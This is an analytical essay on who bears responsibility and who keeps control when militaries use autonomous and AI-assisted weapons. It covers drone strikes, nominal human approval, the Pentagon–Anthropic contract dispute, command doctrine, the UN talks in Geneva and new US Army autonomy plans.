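The last case covers fewer situations than it seems to. A supervisor with four seconds per drone had no real chance to intervene, and blaming that person would mainly protect those who designed the job. An inquiry may also find nobody negligent, as the American inquiry did after the loss of the Tornado.

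Tan's drone swarm, which arrives after its targets have scattered, is a harder case. If the swarm searches for the tanks and breaks the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A time limit would help. If the commander had written "attack this formation within 15 minutes and inside this square, or return", a later attack would clearly have exceeded the order.

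By contrast, responsibility seems easier to assign for a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to a New York Times investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then selected a specific object, probably the propane tanks. If so, the people who sent the drone had already chosen a civilian site, and the software only selected where to hit it.

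### An approval button and a school in Minab

Responsibility is no clearer when a human approves each attack without being able to judge it. On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Witnesses said that AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that in many situations the person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations.

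Mysyshyn's three conditions would test control better than the presence of a button, and an armed force could measure them. Suppose analysts approve all 5,000 recommendations they receive in a month, and a later check finds that about 50 of them, or 1 per cent, were wrong. A record of how long each approval took and what the analyst looked at would help show why the analysts rejected none. Her testimony is expert opinion, not a measurement, but it agrees with the experiments on automation bias.

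During the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation a few weeks before it approved the new targeting doctrine. It remains unclear whether AI software helped to choose the target, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the doctrine reflects lessons from the war.

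Minab is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument, because an outdated map can lead to a strike on the wrong building with or without AI. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope more AI would reduce such errors, for example by automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a human. Like any form of referral, this would work only if the person who received the warning had time to act on it.

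### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who may set such limits. Anthropic provides models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. The company wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting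 of the company, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A supplier may know more about how its model fails than the officers who buy it. The ban Anthropic wanted was stricter than US policy, because the directive allows these weapons if they pass the reviews.

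The Pentagon can reply that elected leaders and military commanders answer for the use of force, while a company does not. A contract that bans a lawful use lets a private firm decide what a commander may do in war. The June memorandum addresses this concern without naming Anthropic. It directs agencies to make sure no company can disable or block an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy.

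The court case does not settle whether the models are reliable. A supplier's technical warning can be correct even if a court rules that the government may exclude that supplier, but being correct does not give the supplier a veto.

### Approval, supervision and command

Those who want a human to approve each attack argue from accountability. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) argues that responsibility comes with a commander's authority, and that weighing that responsibility is a moral judgment no software can take over. In one of Visser's scenarios, two F-35 pilots lose contact with headquarters on their way to attack a hardened facility. After checking their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, they change their route and release their missiles, which then navigate on their own.

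In this story, the pilots can still approve the attack despite the jamming because they are in the aircraft. Uncrewed aircraft on the same mission would have nobody to approve the attack and would have to turn back. Turning back is often acceptable for a planned strike, but if a battery has 13 seconds to stop a missile, requiring approval for every shot may in effect prevent it from firing.

Supervision within tested limits avoids that problem, and it is roughly what the US directive allows for close defence. Its supporters can point out that a machine's error rate under known conditions is much easier to measure than that of a frightened crew at night. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see AI choosing targets in the future, but that humans would need confidence that it would use violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

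Testing helps only if a bad result keeps the weapon out of use or changes how crews use it. Patriot went to war with a fault that tests had already revealed. A Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026, on defences against drones could make such cases more likely. It tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using a system, and allows interim approvals when early tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

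ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review unless a "material change" creates new risk. If a software update to an automatic gun does not count as such a change, the services may not repeat the gun's safety review after the update. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, and there is a good argument for haste, since an undefended base is also dangerous.

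A third approach adjusts control to the mission. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose a model with five levels of autonomy, from software that only recommends to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. Both work at the US National Defense University, but the model is not official policy. High-risk missions get more human involvement, while urgent ones can use more autonomy with safeguards. People must give approval at set checkpoints, and the system keeps a log that investigators can audit. The model fits the evidence that supervision suits some tasks much better than others, and the log would help establish who is responsible for a mistake.

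The riskiest decisions are often the most urgent. If a fast object might be either a missile or an airliner, the risk is high enough to require a human decision, but there is too little time for one. The model does not establish whether risk or urgency should take priority. It also defines meaningful human involvement broadly enough to include "upstream design authority", so an engineer who set a threshold two years earlier might satisfy the definition even if nobody was watching when the guns fired.

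In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose looking for human authority in the commander's earlier decisions. They argue that the popular term "meaningful human control" assumes rather simple machines that a person micromanages. In Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under "mission command", leaders explain their purpose, set the acceptable risk and let subordinates decide how to proceed. A captain who sends a platoon over a hill is still considered to be in command, even though the captain doesn't approve each shot.

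That comparison is persuasive for limits and purposes, and it has the practical advantage that command still works when the radio fails. But the platoon's sergeant can understand why the captain wants the hill, notice that the situation has changed and refuse an unlawful order. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this difference, rating several principles of mission command as both "yes" and "no" for machines, depending on the context. A machine that cannot grasp a purpose needs much narrower orders than a sergeant, and writing them takes the same kind of work as the air-defence order did.

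These positions conflict less than they appear to, because each suits different tasks. When a planned strike takes hours to prepare, requiring human approval adds little delay. In close defence against missiles, people may only be able to set limits in advance and stop the system if necessary. The disagreement is mainly about cases in between, such as a drone that loses its link while hunting for tanks among villages.

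### What Australian officers would have to trust

Doctrine can permit officers to delegate decisions to machines, but officers decide whether to do so. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They chose people from headquarters and field units because earlier observers had found cultural differences between the two. Several participants were particularly concerned about the growing range, precision and speed of modern weapons. This growth is also a main reason for delegating decisions to machines.

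Neads and colleagues argue that an army's shared beliefs affect both how much it values a new technology and how hard the technology is to adopt. In 1940, French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers relied on defence because they doubted that conscripts with little training could carry out an armoured offensive. An army could similarly buy good automatic guns but still require human approval to fire because its officers don't trust them. Conversely, officers who are proud of trusting their subordinates might extend that trust to software that has not proved reliable.

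Eighteen interviews in one army cannot show how common either attitude is. They also took place before most of the fighting that has changed opinions about drones.

Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States also claim to practise mission command, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. But researchers whom Hepworth and colleagues quote found "considerable differences" in how Western armed forces apply it. Australia and Britain also have policies on responsible AI, which generally call for systems that people can trace, explain and govern. Like the American standard of appropriate judgment, these principles do not specify a control mode. Two allies with neighbouring batteries could therefore endorse the same principles but set one battery to automatic and the other to require human approval.

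### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Tan attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about what such weapons are. Under some definitions, a ban would cover almost nothing. Hepworth and colleagues note that China supported a ban in 2018 but based it on technically implausible criteria.

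The official group of experts has also moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new wording is closer to the American wording, and a treaty based on it might permit supervised air defence. Campaigners for a stricter standard could fairly object that "context-appropriate" is as hard to violate as the American "appropriate".

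In September 2026, governments agreed on basic elements for a definition, and a review conference in Geneva was due to consider the next steps from November 16 to 20. Just before the conference, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) urged leaders to act. The article argues that international law governs human decisions, but learning software responds to countless signals around it in ways that nobody specifically intended. This argument is strong for a drone that chooses among unfamiliar targets, but weaker for the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where people reportedly chose the place. Even if governments decided to negotiate a treaty, national policy would continue to govern the use of these weapons until the treaty came into force.

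### New Army manuals for drones

The US Army is revising its operational doctrine to reflect the use of drones in recent wars. Its Maneuver Center of Excellence, which trains infantry and armoured forces, is finalising guidance on small-drone tactics, according to ExecutiveGov. The Fires Center of Excellence, which trains artillery and air-defence soldiers, is updating doctrine on how units counter drones.

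The Army may receive autonomous equipment before the doctrine for using it is ready. On October 1, 2026, the acting secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028. He also told the Army to create autonomous formations, expand careers in robotics and set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to the National Law Review. An autonomous rocket launcher needs more guidance on control modes than a drone that a pilot steers by video. That guidance has to cover who may let the launcher fire, within what limits, and what it does when its link fails.

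The Pentagon's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could settle such questions for all the services, but its published plans concentrate on building forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. The memo of November 30 sets dates for guidance to the armed forces, directions on robotics careers, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to bring together the armed forces and industry, produce affordable uncrewed systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", with no mention of who decides when those systems may fire.
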